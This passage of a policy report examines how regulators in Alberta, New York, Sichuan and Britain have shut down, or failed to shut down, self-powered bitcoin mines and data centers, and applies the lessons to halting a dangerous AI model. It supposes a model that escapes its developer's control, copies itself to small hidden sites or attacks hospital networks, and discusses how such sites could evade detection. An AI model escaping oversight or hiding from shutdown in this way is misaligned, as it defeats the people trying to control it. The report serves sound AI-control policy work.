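| Nobody directly and adversely affected | Not met | Met |
| Within noise limits | Met, after the company stacked hay bales | No evidence of a breach |
| No adverse effect on the environment | Not shown | Not shown |

The problem at first was that Link Global owned the generators but sold the electricity to Block One Technology, which owned the computers. Link Global argued that the two were partners in practice, since Block One's founders held about 10% of Link Global's shares and sat on its board. The commission replied that the law exempts a "person", which can be a company but not a partnership. On March 8, 2021, four days before enforcement staff filed their case, Link Global bought the computers, and from then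 on the commission treated the power as Link Global's own.

Under that rule, a campus like Frontier could not have claimed the exemption even if it were small enough, because VoltaGrid is to generate the power and Oracle owns the chips.

The hay bales had solved the noise problem at Sturgeon by August, but the commission still would not assume that the plant affected nobody, because the neighbors had never had a chance to raise other concerns. Alberta also requires an environmental approval for most gas-fired plants larger than 1 MW. The commission thought both plants' emissions were probably harmless, but Link Global had neither obtained approval for the plants nor shown that they didn't need it.

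On August 19, 2021, the commission ordered Link Global to shut down both plants, report its progress within three days and confirm within seven that they were off. The company would have to file a full application to restart Sturgeon, but only provide the missing environmental paperwork to restart Kirkwall, where nobody had complained.

Leaving the grid freed Link Global from some regulation. The commission found that the Electric Utilities Act, which governs the electricity market, had never applied to either site. But a different law requires approval for power plants, whether or not they are connected to the grid. Texas regulators have no equivalent power over Frontier, where the plant's main state approval is an air permit.

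Bankes (2021), in *Off-Grid Energy for Bitcoin Mines in Alberta*, criticized the exemption because it let owners judge whether their own plants would harm anyone. The commission abolished the exemption in March 2022, and plants of 1 MW or more now generally need approval even if the owner uses all the power.

### The third plant

Three weeks after the August order, enforcement staff began investigating a third unapproved plant, in Westlock, according to Rocky Mountain Outlook's *BC company fined 400k for unregulated Sturgeon County power plant*. The plant had six generators with a total capacity of 8.85 MW, slightly more than the other two plants combined.

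The Alberta Utilities Commission's *Allegations against Green Block Mining Corp* (2022), which uses the company's later name, says that the Westlock plant began operating on March 10, 2021, two days before staff filed their case about Sturgeon. It ran until November 30, when the company stopped it voluntarily, but only after staff had asked the commission for another shutdown order. Staff also accused the company of concealing its actions. They later withdrew concealment as a separate charge and proposed that the commission consider it when setting the penalty.

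Link Global appears to have obeyed the August order, but for more than three months afterward it ran a larger plant that the order did not cover. An order to close one plant also does not stop the owner from using the same generators and computers elsewhere. By October 2021 the Sturgeon plant had moved, according to CoinDesk's *Link Global Faces $7.1M Fine From Alberta Utilities Regulator* (2021).

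### The penalty

Enforcement staff first asked for about C$7 million, their estimate of what the company had gained from the Sturgeon and Kirkwall plants. Almost C$2 million of that came from generating electricity and more than C$5 million from mining bitcoin. Staff needed audited accounts to settle on a figure, but the company repeatedly failed to provide them.

In December 2023, with a three-year legal deadline approaching, the two sides settled for a penalty of C$346,500 and up to C$60,000 in legal costs. The company also agreed never to operate in Alberta again. The commission acknowledged that the original claim might have been based on an incomplete understanding of the business.

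Link Global's director swore that the company had never mined bitcoin at its Alberta plants, and its records showed only about C$520,100 in revenue from them. In 2021, when it was trying to qualify for the exemption, the company had told the commission that it owned the computers and that the bitcoin they earned went into a wallet it controlled. The two accounts are hard to reconcile.

The company said it was insolvent and paid C$160,000 of the smaller penalty in two installments. In March 2024 the Alberta Utilities Commission refused to give it more time to pay the remaining C$186,500 (*Decision on Application for Review and Variance of Decision 26379-D05-2023*, 2024).

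### Finding small off-grid sites

Other companies besides Link Global also powered bitcoin mines this way. In February 2024 the commission fined Avex Energy more than C$240,000 for running an unapproved gas generator in central Alberta and selling the power to a bitcoin miner. In May it fined Energy Sustain Services C$10,000 for a plant of almost 1.5 MW in Brazeau County, according to CTV News' *Alberta Utilities Commission fines another unlicenced power generator mining bitcoin*. Noise complaints began the day the plant started running. Energy Sustain had consulted residents and wrongly believed its plant was small enough to be exempt.

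The commission also first learned of Link Global through neighbors' complaints, but those were about the company's second plant. The first, at Kirkwall, had started two months earlier. The nearest home there is about two kilometers away, and the plant ran for almost 14 months without a noise complaint. It became part of the case only because Link Global and enforcement staff included it in their settlement talks.

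A site this small could still run hundreds of copies of an AI model that fits on one server. If cooling and other equipment add 20% to the power the computers use, a 5 MW plant has about 4.2 MW left for the computers. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips draws roughly 10 kW, so the plant could power about 420 servers, or more than 3,300 chips. That is far too few chips to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

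Nobody could hide a campus like Frontier, which has applied for permits and is visible in satellite photos. Small sites are harder to find, which matters particularly if the concern is an AI model that has copied itself to other computers. The commission learned about the Sturgeon County plant because it kept people awake. To find a site that disturbed no one, officials would have to search deliberately, using gas production records, heat in satellite images or sales of AI chips.

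### What the commission could have done if Link Global had refused

The commission never had to force a generator off, so the case doesn't show how well its powers work against an owner who refuses to comply. Those powers are strong on paper. The Province of Alberta's *Alberta Utilities Commission Act* (2007), in its June 2013 text, lets the commission order anyone to stop breaking the laws it enforces. In urgent cases, the commission can issue the order without first notifying the company, which then has ten days to ask for the order to be changed. An appeal does not suspend the order unless the commission agrees.

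Sheriffs, bailiffs and police must help the commission when it asks and follow its directions. A judge can jail someone for contempt if they defy an order. The commission can impose penalties of up to C$1 million a day, and a court can impose fines of up to C$3 million a day. Either can also take away what the company gained.

Police could get officials through the gate, but someone would still have to stop the machines safely. At Sturgeon, MAGA's staff knew the site and controlled the gas, which was the computers' only source of power. It is unclear whether the commission could have ordered MAGA to cut off the gas, because the commission can stop an activity only if it is unlawful, and MAGA was apparently selling its gas legally. A separate agency, the Alberta Energy Regulator, oversees wells in Alberta.

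The fines would deter a small bitcoin company more than a large AI developer. Thomas estimates that AI data centers earn roughly US$27,000 to US$33,000 in revenue per megawatt per day. At that rate, the maximum fine of C$3 million, or a little over US$2 million, would equal a day's revenue at a site of around 65 to 80 MW. At a larger site, the penalty would be less than a day's revenue unless the court also took the site's gains. Those gains can be hard to calculate, as the bitcoin company's missing accounts show.

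A large company would also have lawyers ready to ask a court to pause the order. In July 2026 the Alberta Energy Regulator ordered Sumerian, an oil and gas company, to suspend operations. A judge temporarily blocked the order, even though the law broadly shields the regulator's decisions from the courts, according to MLT Aikins' *Not beyond reproach* (2026). The utilities commission's decisions have similar protection, so an AI company might likewise persuade a judge to let its generators run during the case.

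### Alberta's rules for AI data centers in 2026

Alberta now encourages AI companies to supply their own electricity. *So You Want to Supply Your Own Power*, by the law firm Bennett Jones, describes the government's "bring your own power" policy, limits on large new grid connections and a levy on data centers that use the grid. The province also adopted a Data Centre Regulation in 2026, which is listed in *Acts and Regulations* by the grid operator, AESO.

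These policies could reduce the number of data centers that a utility can disconnect, but a large off-grid site still needs the Alberta Utilities Commission's approval for its power plant. The commission has its best chance to intervene at this stage, before anyone has installed a generator. In March 2023 it rejected a 96 MW off-grid gas plant that Mojek Resources wanted to build for a bitcoin mine, according to the commission's *Gage Bitcoin Mine Power Plant* (2023).

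Mojek had not properly consulted people living nearby. It also said in its application that it would own the bitcoin mine, but admitted at the hearing that another company would. Alberta lets a data center use off-grid power from someone else's generators only if the data center's operator owns or rents the property and uses all the electricity. Mojek had not shown that the mining company would do either. Without that exemption, the mine would have had to take its power from the grid, and Mojek would have had to sell its electricity through the public market.

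An AI developer with good lawyers could avoid both mistakes. Once its plant had every approval, the commission would have no obvious grounds to shut the plant down over what the computers were doing. The order against Link Global depended on the plants being unlawful, and running a dangerous AI model on lawfully generated electricity does not by itself break Alberta's power plant laws.

The commission might be able to prepare for that case when it approves a plant. It has to consider whether a proposed plant is in the public interest, including its "social and economic effects". A lawyer could argue that this lets the commission approve a plant on the condition that the owner stop all generation, including backup, if the government declares an AI emergency. That would be a new use of a law written with noise, pollution and local jobs in mind, and a developer would probably challenge it. But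 if the condition survived, breaking it would make the plant unlawful, and the commission could then issue the same kind of order it gave Link Global.

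## New York's attempt to close the Greenidge bitcoin power plant

On June 30, 2022, New York State refused to renew the air permit for Greenidge, a gas-fired power plant on Seneca Lake that uses much of its electricity to mine bitcoin. Greenidge appealed and kept running. The state settled in November 2025 and agreed to draft a new five-year permit. The plant and its computers have stopped at times, but never because of the state.

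### From coal to bitcoin

The plant is in the town of Torrey, near the village of Dresden, and can generate about 107 MW. It burned coal until 2011. According to the New York State Department of Environmental Conservation's *Decision of the Regional Director* (2024), Greenidge converted the plant to gas, and the state gave it an operating permit in 2016, expecting it to supply the grid when demand was high. The plant restarted in February 2017. Greenidge tested bitcoin mining there in 2019 and expanded it in 2020.

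The table uses figures that Greenidge gave the state. The plant itself used the rest of the output.

| Period | Sold to the grid (MWh) | Used for mining (MWh) | Mining's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 203,918 | 0 | 0% |
| 2019 | 61,232 | 7,812 | 11% |
| 2020 | 215,588 | 132,215 | 35% |
| January–June 2021 | 76,486 | 112,474 | 55% |

In the first half of 2021 the computers drew about 26 MW on average. The whole plant averaged 47 MW, less than half its capacity, so Greenidge had plenty of room to add machines.

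The company, which changed its name to Vulcan Infrastructure and Power in July 2026, says it generates all the power its New York operation needs (Vulcan Infrastructure and Power's *Form 10-Q* (2026)). Losing the air permit would therefore have cut off the computers' main supply, even though the plant has a grid connection.

### Why the state refused the permit

New York's 2019 climate law requires the state's greenhouse gas emissions to fall to 60% of their 1990 level by 2030 and 15% by 2050. Before issuing a permit, a state agency must consider whether the permit would interfere with those limits. If it would, the agency must explain why the permit is justified anyway and identify alternatives or ways to reduce the emissions.

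The New York State Department of Environmental Conservation (2022) received about 4,000 public comments before it refused to renew the plant's air permit. Its staff found that the plant's emissions averaged just over 160,000 tons a year from 2017 to 2019 and rose to about 416,000 tons in 2020, mainly because of mining. Greenidge projected 1.05 million tons a year through 2026, including emissions from producing and transporting the gas. Staff also concluded that the grid did not need the plant, which had sat idle for about six years without causing any known reliability problem.

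Greenidge argued that its emissions would be only 0.23% of the state's 2030 limit. The correct figure is 0.39%, and 0.23% is their share of the state's 1990 emissions. Its better argument was that it had not asked to emit more than its 2016 permit allowed. The department replied that actual emissions were what mattered, and that these had been far lower before the mining began.

Greenidge also offered to cut its permitted emissions by 40% by the end of 2025 and to emit no carbon by 2035. Staff considered the offer too vague because the company had no concrete plan for doing either.

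### How the plant kept running

Greenidge's permit expired on September 6, 2021, almost ten months before the refusal. The company had applied to renew it that March. Under section 401(2) of New York's State Administrative Procedure Act, if a business applies to renew in time, its old permit stays in force until the agency makes a final decision. If the agency refuses, the permit lasts until the deadline for challenging the refusal in court, or until a later date that the court sets.

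The June 2022 refusal was not final because Greenidge could still appeal within the department. The owners told Gothamist (*Permit denied*) that the decision would not interrupt their operations for now.

The department's decision became final on May 8, 2024. In New York, a company normally has four months to challenge such a decision, so the old permit would have expired in early September. Greenidge sued on August 15 and asked for a temporary restraining order five days later. In November the court annulled the refusal, which left the renewal application pending again and the old permit in force.

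The main argument for this rule is that an agency could otherwise close a business by taking too long over its paperwork. The rule also protects companies from refusals that turn out to be unlawful. If Greenidge had shut down in June 2022, it would have been closed for more than 28 months by the time it won in court.

The plant's opponents saw the delay as a way around the law. In May 2024, they complained in Earthjustice's *Another Decision Upholds Denial of Cryptominer Greenidge Generation’s Air Permit* that Greenidge continued to "operate, profit, and pollute" almost two years after New York denied its air permit.

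### The appeals and the settlement

The later dates in this table come from the Climate Litigation Database's *Greenidge Generation LLC v. New York State Department of Environmental Conservation*.

| Date | Step | Days since the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| July 28, 2022 | Greenidge requests a hearing | 28 |
| September 22, 2023 | The department's administrative law judge sends three issues to a hearing | 449 |
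| May 8, 2024 | A regional director cancels the hearing and upholds the refusal | 678 |
| August 15, 2024 | Greenidge sues | 777 |
| November 14, 2024 | A state trial court annuls the refusal | 868 |
| November 7, 2025 | Greenidge and the state settle | 1,226 |
| February 11, 2026 | An appeals court dismisses the remaining appeal, as both sides had agreed | 1,322 |

The trial judge, Vincent Dinolfo, ruled that the department could refuse a permit under the climate law and had reasonably found that Greenidge's emissions conflicted with it. But he found it arbitrary that the department hadn't gone on to consider whether the plant was justified anyway. Greenidge won the case and counted it as the seventh court decision in its favor, while Earthjustice's *New York Supreme Court Upholds DEC's Authority to Enforce Climate Law* called the ruling a "precedent-setting win". The state could still use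 the climate law to refuse permits to other plants.

Greenidge accused the department of refusing the permit because it disapproved of bitcoin mining. The court rejected that claim, but the department's judge had ruled in 2023 that the purpose of the electricity could affect whether the emissions were justified. A New York official could perhaps weigh the risks of an AI project when deciding whether to permit its power plant, but only if the plant needed a permit and its emissions conflicted with the climate limits. The US nuclear regulator and Alberta's utilities commission have much less basis for considering what a customer's computers do.

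After the ruling, the department scheduled a hearing on whether the plant was justified. It postponed the hearing from June 2025 to August, according to Finger Lakes Daily News' *Greenidge Evidentiary Hearings Postponed Again*. It then postponed it to November because Greenidge wanted more time, according to *Greenidge air permit hearing postponed to November* (2025). The two sides settled the week before the hearing was due to start.

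Greenidge says the settlement requires it to reduce its permitted emissions by 44% by 2030, and its actual emissions by 25%. If the 44% cut applies to the old limit of about 642,000 tons a year, the new limit would be about 359,000 tons. An older gas-fired steam plant emits roughly 0.6 tons per megawatt-hour, so Greenidge could average about 68 MW over the year under that limit. It averaged 47 MW in early 2021, when more than half of its output went to bitcoin mining.

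In the settlement, the state agreed only to issue a draft air permit for public comment, although *New York reverses course, grants Greenidge new air permit amid fierce backlash* (2025) described the permit as approved. In August 2026, Greenidge was still warning investors that it might never receive the final permit, and there is no sign that the state has issued it since.

The old permit's expiry date passed more than five years ago, so Greenidge has operated for the full five years it requested in its renewal application without ever getting the renewal. Earthjustice's *Governor Hochul Abandons NY Climate Law and Communities in Back-Room Deal* objects that the settlement would allow at least five more years.

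### What did stop the computers

Faulty equipment and the price of bitcoin interrupted mining far more than the state did. The plant's switchgear was damaged in November 2025. Replacing it and doing routine annual maintenance took the plant offline for about 35 days in the second quarter of 2026.

By then most of the computers were already idle. Greenidge hosts about 17,000 machines for NY 1 Mining, and in the second quarter of 2026 its hosted machines used 91% less electricity than a year earlier. The repairs alone don't explain the drop, since they closed the plant for less than two fifths of that quarter, and hosting revenue had fallen just as steeply in the first quarter, when the plant was selling a lot of power to the grid. The likely reason is that mining had become unprofitable. In the first half of 2026, the company's cost of mining a bitcoin was 171.5% of the coin's value, according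 to *Dresden power plant could shift from Bitcoin mining to AI data centers* (Mantius, 2026).

The two companies then disputed the profits from selling the unused electricity. They settled on December 3, 2026, and Greenidge agreed to remove 17,090 machines from the racks at Dresden, according to an AI-generated news report, Basis Desk's *Greenidge Settles Mining Hosting Arbitration for $2.8M* (2026). If the report is right, the settlement will clear out most of the mine about seven months after the contract dispute began in May.

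### The mining moratorium

New York also passed a two-year moratorium on permits for some bitcoin power plants, effective November 22, 2022. During that time, the state could not issue new air permits to fossil-fuel plants that supply behind-the-meter power to "proof-of-work" mining, the energy-intensive method bitcoin uses. It also could not renew permits if doing so would increase the power used for mining.

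The moratorium covered only applications filed after it took effect, so Greenidge, which had applied 20 months earlier, was exempt. A second bitcoin plant, run by Digihost in North Tonawanda, was also still operating about four years after its permit expired, according to Gothamist's *Upstate NY groups demand Hochul stop delaying decision on Bitcoin gas plant*.

Mines that bought electricity from the grid could continue operating and expand. The law did not restrict AI data centers, so a developer could have applied for a permit to burn gas for AI during the moratorium. The two-year moratorium ended on November 22, 2024, eight days after the court annulled the state's refusal to renew Greenidge's permit.

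The moratorium could stop new mines of this kind from opening, but it gave officials no way to turn off a running one. The pause on data centers that Governor Kathy Hochul ordered in July 2026 has a similar limit. It covers permits for facilities that use 50 MW or more, according to *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* (Misdary, 2026).

Greenidge's owner may test that pause. According to *What an AI project at Dresden could mean for Seneca Lake* (2026), it is exploring a 14 MW AI facility at Dresden, which would be well under the threshold. It has also asked for the right to draw 260 MW from the grid, which would put it well over the threshold if it used all of that power for computing. In July, the department told Misdary that it had received no application for the change, but it would not say whether the pause applied.

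Mantius reports that the company has approval for 60 MW of that grid power. This is more than twice what its bitcoin machines drew in early 2021, so once the connection is ready, New York could no longer shut down computers on that scale just by refusing the air permit.

### Sichuan's weekend shutdown

New York failed to close the Greenidge plant in three years, while the Chinese province of Sichuan took about two days to shut down bitcoin mines. On Friday, June 18, 2021, Sichuan officials told power companies to stop supplying the mines. The companies had until Sunday to cut off 26 suspected mines and until the following Friday to report on any others. Miners began switching off their machines that weekend.

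Sichuan had encouraged mining to use surplus hydropower in the rainy season, so many miners expected officials to spare them. The order made no such exception. But it worked mainly through companies that sold electricity. A mine with its own dam had no supplier to cut it off, so local officials had to find it and make the owner stop. A mine that bought power privately from a small dam could continue if the dam's owner would take the risk.

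CNBC reported in December 2021 on a miner in China who had spread his machines over several sites and powered them from small local sources, including dams, that were not connected to the main grid.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, estimated that China's share of the world's bitcoin mining fell from 44% in May 2021 to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22% in September. The true share that summer was probably well above zero, because nobody could have rebuilt that much capacity in a month. The estimate depends on miners' internet addresses, which they can disguise, and the Cambridge researchers thought that many had kept working in secret. In November 2025, Reuters reported that China's share had recovered to about 14%.

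### Why one took days and the other took years

Sichuan's officials could give orders directly to the miners' power suppliers, many of them state-owned, and the miners had little chance of getting a court to intervene. New York had to persuade the plant's owner, the state's own administrative judge and then a court, and the plant could legally stay open in the meantime.

Sichuan's method would not have helped much at Greenidge, because the same company owns the power plant and runs the mine. The nearest outside supplier is Empire Pipeline, which has a contract to carry up to 15,000 million British thermal units of gas a day to the site. Empire is a federally regulated interstate pipeline, so New York could not simply have ordered it to stop deliveries.

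A shutdown can be quick even when the same company produces and uses the power. Alberta's Link Global owned both its generators and its computers, and it turned the generators off at night within six days of the first order. Whether an order takes effect before or after the appeals matters more. The US nuclear regulator made its order against the Peach Bottom nuclear plant effective immediately, which gave the owner a strong reason to fix the problem quickly. Greenidge, by contrast, could earn money for as long as its case lasted.

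New York's environmental commissioner can act faster when an activity presents an imminent danger to public health or welfare, or is likely to do irreparable damage to natural resources. The commissioner can then order someone to stop the activity at once and hold the hearing afterward. This power was a poor fit for Greenidge, because the state's case was about meeting emissions limits for 2030 and 2050. A dangerous AI model could be a much more urgent threat, but the power covers only environmental matters. A court would probably let the commissioner use it against a gas plant that was poisoning its neighbors, but probably not against one that was lawfully supplying electricity to the model.

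## Britain's proposed power to shut down data centers

In mid-2026, members of both houses of the British Parliament proposed that a government minister should be able to order a data center to shut down in an AI emergency. The order would apply to the whole facility, so it would cover computers running on gas engines, diesel generators or batteries as well as those running on the grid. The government rejected the proposal in September. In October it proposed other powers over AI companies, but it is unclear whether these include the power to order a shutdown.

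Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed the first version as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates Britain's computer security rules for essential services. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists 11 other MPs as sponsors: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru and one independent. ControlAI, which Computer Weekly describes as a group campaigning for stricter AI regulation, worked with Sobel on the proposal.

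### When the minister could act

NC12 would not give the minister this power directly. It would allow the government to create the power later, through regulations. The minister could then order the shutdown of a data center, or only of an AI system running there, given reasonable grounds to believe that:

- a computer system that an essential service relies on had suffered a "security or operational compromise";
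- an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise, whether or not a person was directing it; and
- the compromise posed a "catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is one with a reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or essential services; significant damage to Britain's security, defense or intelligence capabilities; or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

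The minister could act before hospitals or power plants stopped working. The bill's definition of a compromise includes unauthorized access to a system and anything that enables it (UK Parliament, *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*, 2026). But a dangerous result in a safety test would not be enough by itself to let the minister act.

NC12 also has a gap for unreleased models, because it covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to organizations that provide essential services. If a new model escaped its developer's control during internal testing and broke into a hospital network, the minister would probably have no power to act under NC12, because hardly anyone outside the company would have had access to the model. The gap is odd because the same clause would require data centers that train AI models to install shutdown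 equipment.

The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving an order and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each house. The shutdown could continue without Parliament's approval.

The proposal's wording on superintelligence appears only in a list of subjects for a separate report, which the minister would have to give Parliament every six months. This wording has no effect on when the minister could order a shutdown. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* overstates the wording's importance by saying that the proposal could put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time.

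### What operators would have to prepare

Under the regulations, data center operators would have to install the equipment needed to carry out an order, provide secure channels for the minister to reach them, and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report what happened and take steps to prevent a repeat before the data center could restart.

The exercises might be the most useful part, because a rehearsal might have uncovered the problems that made Link Global take six days to switch off its generators in Alberta.

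The bill contains little of this. A submission on the UK Parliament website called the bill's framework for safely shutting down compromised AI systems inadequate, partly because nothing required the technical means to do so.

NC12 would leave most of the practical details to the regulations. It sets no deadline for switching a site off and names no one to approve a restart. It also doesn't specify whether the equipment must let the minister cut the power directly, or whether a secure phone line and a written procedure would be enough.

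An operator that broke the preparation rules would commit a crime. The regulations could also let the minister, or someone the minister chose, close the premises, turn systems off and take "any other action necessary to control the risk". Either could act if they reasonably believed that someone had committed an offense under those rules or might be about to.

Failing to prepare for a shutdown would be an offense, but NC12 does not explicitly make it an offense to refuse the shutdown order itself. An operator could install all the equipment, hold every exercise and then refuse to switch off, and its lawyers could argue that the minister had no power to send anyone in. The regulations could fix this by making it one of the operator's duties to obey the order. A court might also interpret the clause broadly, but it would be risky to leave that question until an emergency.

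NC12 would let operators ask the High Court to cancel or change the requirements, or to order compensation, but only after officials had used their powers to close a site or turn systems off. A company that obeyed the original order would have to rely on judicial review, the ordinary way to challenge a government decision in court. The clause would not let a site restart automatically while the case continued, whereas Greenidge kept its bitcoin plant running throughout its appeals in New York.

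### A site with its own generators

If Frontier, the off-grid campus in Texas, were in Britain, the order would go to Vantage, which will run the data center. Vantage's staff could cut the power to the buildings without stopping the gas engines, and the order would also cover any batteries or diesel generators. Texas's SB6, by contrast, covers only the grid supply.

NC12's duties apply only to the data center's operator. VoltaGrid, which is to run Frontier's engines, and Energy Transfer, which is to supply the gas, would not have to install anything or join the exercises. This would matter mainly if Vantage refused to cooperate, because officials would then probably want help from one of the other two companies, and neither would have practiced.

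The power to take "any other action necessary" might let officials order the gas supplier to close its valve. But the phrase is vague, and a gas company would probably want the regulations to mention gas suppliers explicitly.

NC12 might also miss small sites. It borrows the bill's definition of a data center, and the bill generally regulates data centers whose computers can draw at least 1 MW, or 10 MW if a company runs the data center only for itself. Technology minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs that capacity was a proxy for how essential a data center was, and that smaller ones could partly come under the bill as critical suppliers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026).

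If the same thresholds applied to shutdown orders, a site with about 4.2 MW of computers, the size of Link Global's Sturgeon plant, would be covered if it rented them to other companies but not if it used them all itself. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, proposed letting the communications regulator, Ofcom, add smaller data centers whose failure would do serious harm. Her test depends mainly on who a data center's customers are, so it would do little to bring in an obscure site running a copied AI model.

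### The version in the House of Lords

The House of Commons debated the bill on June 16, 2026. Sobel told MPs that having data centers in Britain lets the government regulate them, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). MPs rejected a separate proposal for a strategy on foreign technology by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The bill went to the Lords the next day without Sobel's clause.

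Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed a revised version with Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding, a Conservative. The revised version appears in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Clement-Jones called the power a "vital safety net" and stressed that it was a last resort, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

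The revised clause applies to AI providers as well as data center operators, so a company like OpenAI would also have to prepare for a shutdown. It sets a maximum sentence of two years in prison for breaking the preparation rules, whereas Sobel's version left the penalty open. It also covers any AI system operating from a data center, so it no longer leaves out unreleased models.

The table shows how the two versions would probably apply in four situations, assuming any attack is serious enough to pose a catastrophic risk.

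| Situation | Sobel's version | Clement-Jones's version |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers use a popular AI service, running in Britain, to attack hospitals | Minister can order a shutdown | Minister can order a shutdown |
| An unreleased model attacks hospitals from a British data center | Probably no power | Minister can order the data center to shut down |
| A popular AI service, running abroad, attacks British hospitals | Probably no power | Minister can order the provider to stop, but may be unable to enforce it |
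| A model fails a safety test but has not compromised anything | No power | No power |

Adding the prison terms also disrupted the clause's numbering, so the rules on written notice and appeals refer to the wrong subsections. Parliament's lawyers could easily correct that.

Clement-Jones proposed a separate clause that comes closer to covering the last situation. It would let the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, set safety standards for the most capable AI systems and require a company to suspend any system that did not meet them. The institute could act before an attack, but only if the AI system's capabilities posed a material risk to the computer systems behind essential services.

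### The government's objection and the replies

The government rejected the shutdown power in September, objecting that AI systems abroad would keep running. This is a serious limitation, because many of the largest AI campuses are in the United States and a model may have copies in several countries. But the power could still stop an attack that depended on computers in Britain. Any country's shutdown power has the same limitation, so this objection alone is a weak reason for Britain not to have one.

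Clement-Jones's version partly answers the objection because the minister could send an order to a foreign provider with many British users. The provider would have some reason to obey if it had staff or property in Britain, but could probably ignore the order if it had neither.

In the June debate, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, warned about British dependence on American technology. She mentioned that the US government had recently withdrawn foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The example also shows that a government with authority over an AI developer can cut off users in other countries, which Britain cannot do with most leading models.

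*An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports a similar response to the peers' proposal, that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. This would complement the shutdown power, since moving more AI computing to Britain would put more of it within reach of a shutdown order.

A shutdown could also do a lot of damage. Sobel quoted the government's view that data centers "underpin almost all economic activity and innovation". Shutting down a data center that hosts both hospital records and an AI model could disrupt the services the minister was trying to protect. NC12 would allow a narrower order against the AI system alone, but it does not explicitly require the minister to choose the least harmful option.

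Shutdown equipment might also give attackers a new target. Several MPs in the June debate worried about remote kill switches in Chinese-made devices. One cited hundreds of Chinese buses in Norway and Denmark that might have been vulnerable to remote shutdown. A control that let a minister turn off every large data center would be far more valuable to a hostile government, so securing its communication channels would be very important.

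Britain may already have enough legal authority for some emergencies. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the government can make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including by disrupting energy supplies or health services. The regulations can prohibit activities and let officials seize property. They lapse seven days after the government presents them to Parliament unless both houses approve them.

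An AI attack that met NC12's definition of an emergency would probably also qualify as one under the Act. No government appears to have used the Act's powers, and it does not require data centers to install shutdown equipment or rehearse shutdowns. NC12 would therefore do more to prepare Britain for a shutdown than to expand its legal authority.

### What the government proposed instead

The bill already allowed ministers to give some organizations binding directions on national security grounds. In late summer, the government proposed extending this power to more organizations and letting ministers give a new kind of direction about their suppliers. A minister could order a company that provides an essential service to stop using, remove, or disable a supplier's products, even if the supplier was abroad.

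With that power, a minister could tell British hospitals and power companies to stop using a foreign AI service. This would partly address the problem the government raised about systems running abroad, because it would protect British customers without requiring access to the computers. It would not stop the model from running or from attacking Britain in other ways.

A minister might also try to use such a direction to make a British data center disable particular servers. The process looks too slow for an attack already under way. The government would first have to identify the organizations in regulations, which could take effect immediately in urgent cases but would lapse after 28 days without Parliament's approval. The minister would normally have to consult both the organization and the supplier, although national security could justify skipping the consultation. The direction would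 have to allow a reasonable time to comply.

On October 19 the government proposed another amendment, this one about AI. It was meant to help officials understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The details would come later, in regulations and a consultation with industry. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government would have broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

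Unlike NC12, inspections and tests could help officials find a dangerous model before an emergency. But investigating an incident and preventing a repeat are different from stopping an attack in progress. Regulations meant to prevent a repeat could conceivably allow officials to suspend a system, though it is unclear whether the October amendment would permit this.

The bill was still before the House of Lords when the government proposed this amendment. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists Lords committee sittings on September 1 and 3, and the bill does not appear to have become law by early December.

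### On-site power in Britain

The Data Centre Covenant of November 2026 allows British data centers to generate their own power while they wait for a grid connection. It is unclear whether developers must accept any shutdown condition in return. Until a site is connected, officials could not cut off its power through the utility.

NC12 could have helped with these sites before they opened. It would have required the minister to publish guidance for planning and licensing authorities on using their existing powers to make shutdown orders easier to carry out. A local authority considering a data center with its own gas plant could then have tried to make shutdown equipment a condition of planning permission.

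## Proposals for a shutdown that also reaches on-site power

Few published plans for shutting down dangerous AI deal with the generators and batteries at a data center. The bills before the US Congress would let officials order an AI company to stop a model, but none appears to require equipment that can cut power to the computers. Engineers could build that equipment from parts that refineries and chemical plants already use. The harder questions are who should control it and whether they would learn of the danger in time to use it.

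### What researchers have proposed

Three papers on halting AI come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI thinks advanced AI will probably cause human extinction unless governments restrict it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes ways for countries to check that others are keeping an agreement. One is to unplug a data center from both its primary and backup power supplies. Because the country would already have agreed to stop, the site's own staff could do this while foreign inspectors watched. This would help a government prove that it had shut a site down, but would do little against an operator that refused to let anyone in.

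Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses the term "Off Switch" for the technology, laws and institutions that would let a legitimate authority halt dangerous AI worldwide, for decades if necessary. It leaves the design open. Its research questions include who should control the switch, what chain of command it needs, how many false alarms would be tolerable, and whether a US president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow would have the legal power to do it. None of its questions about the switch covers how data centers get their electricity.

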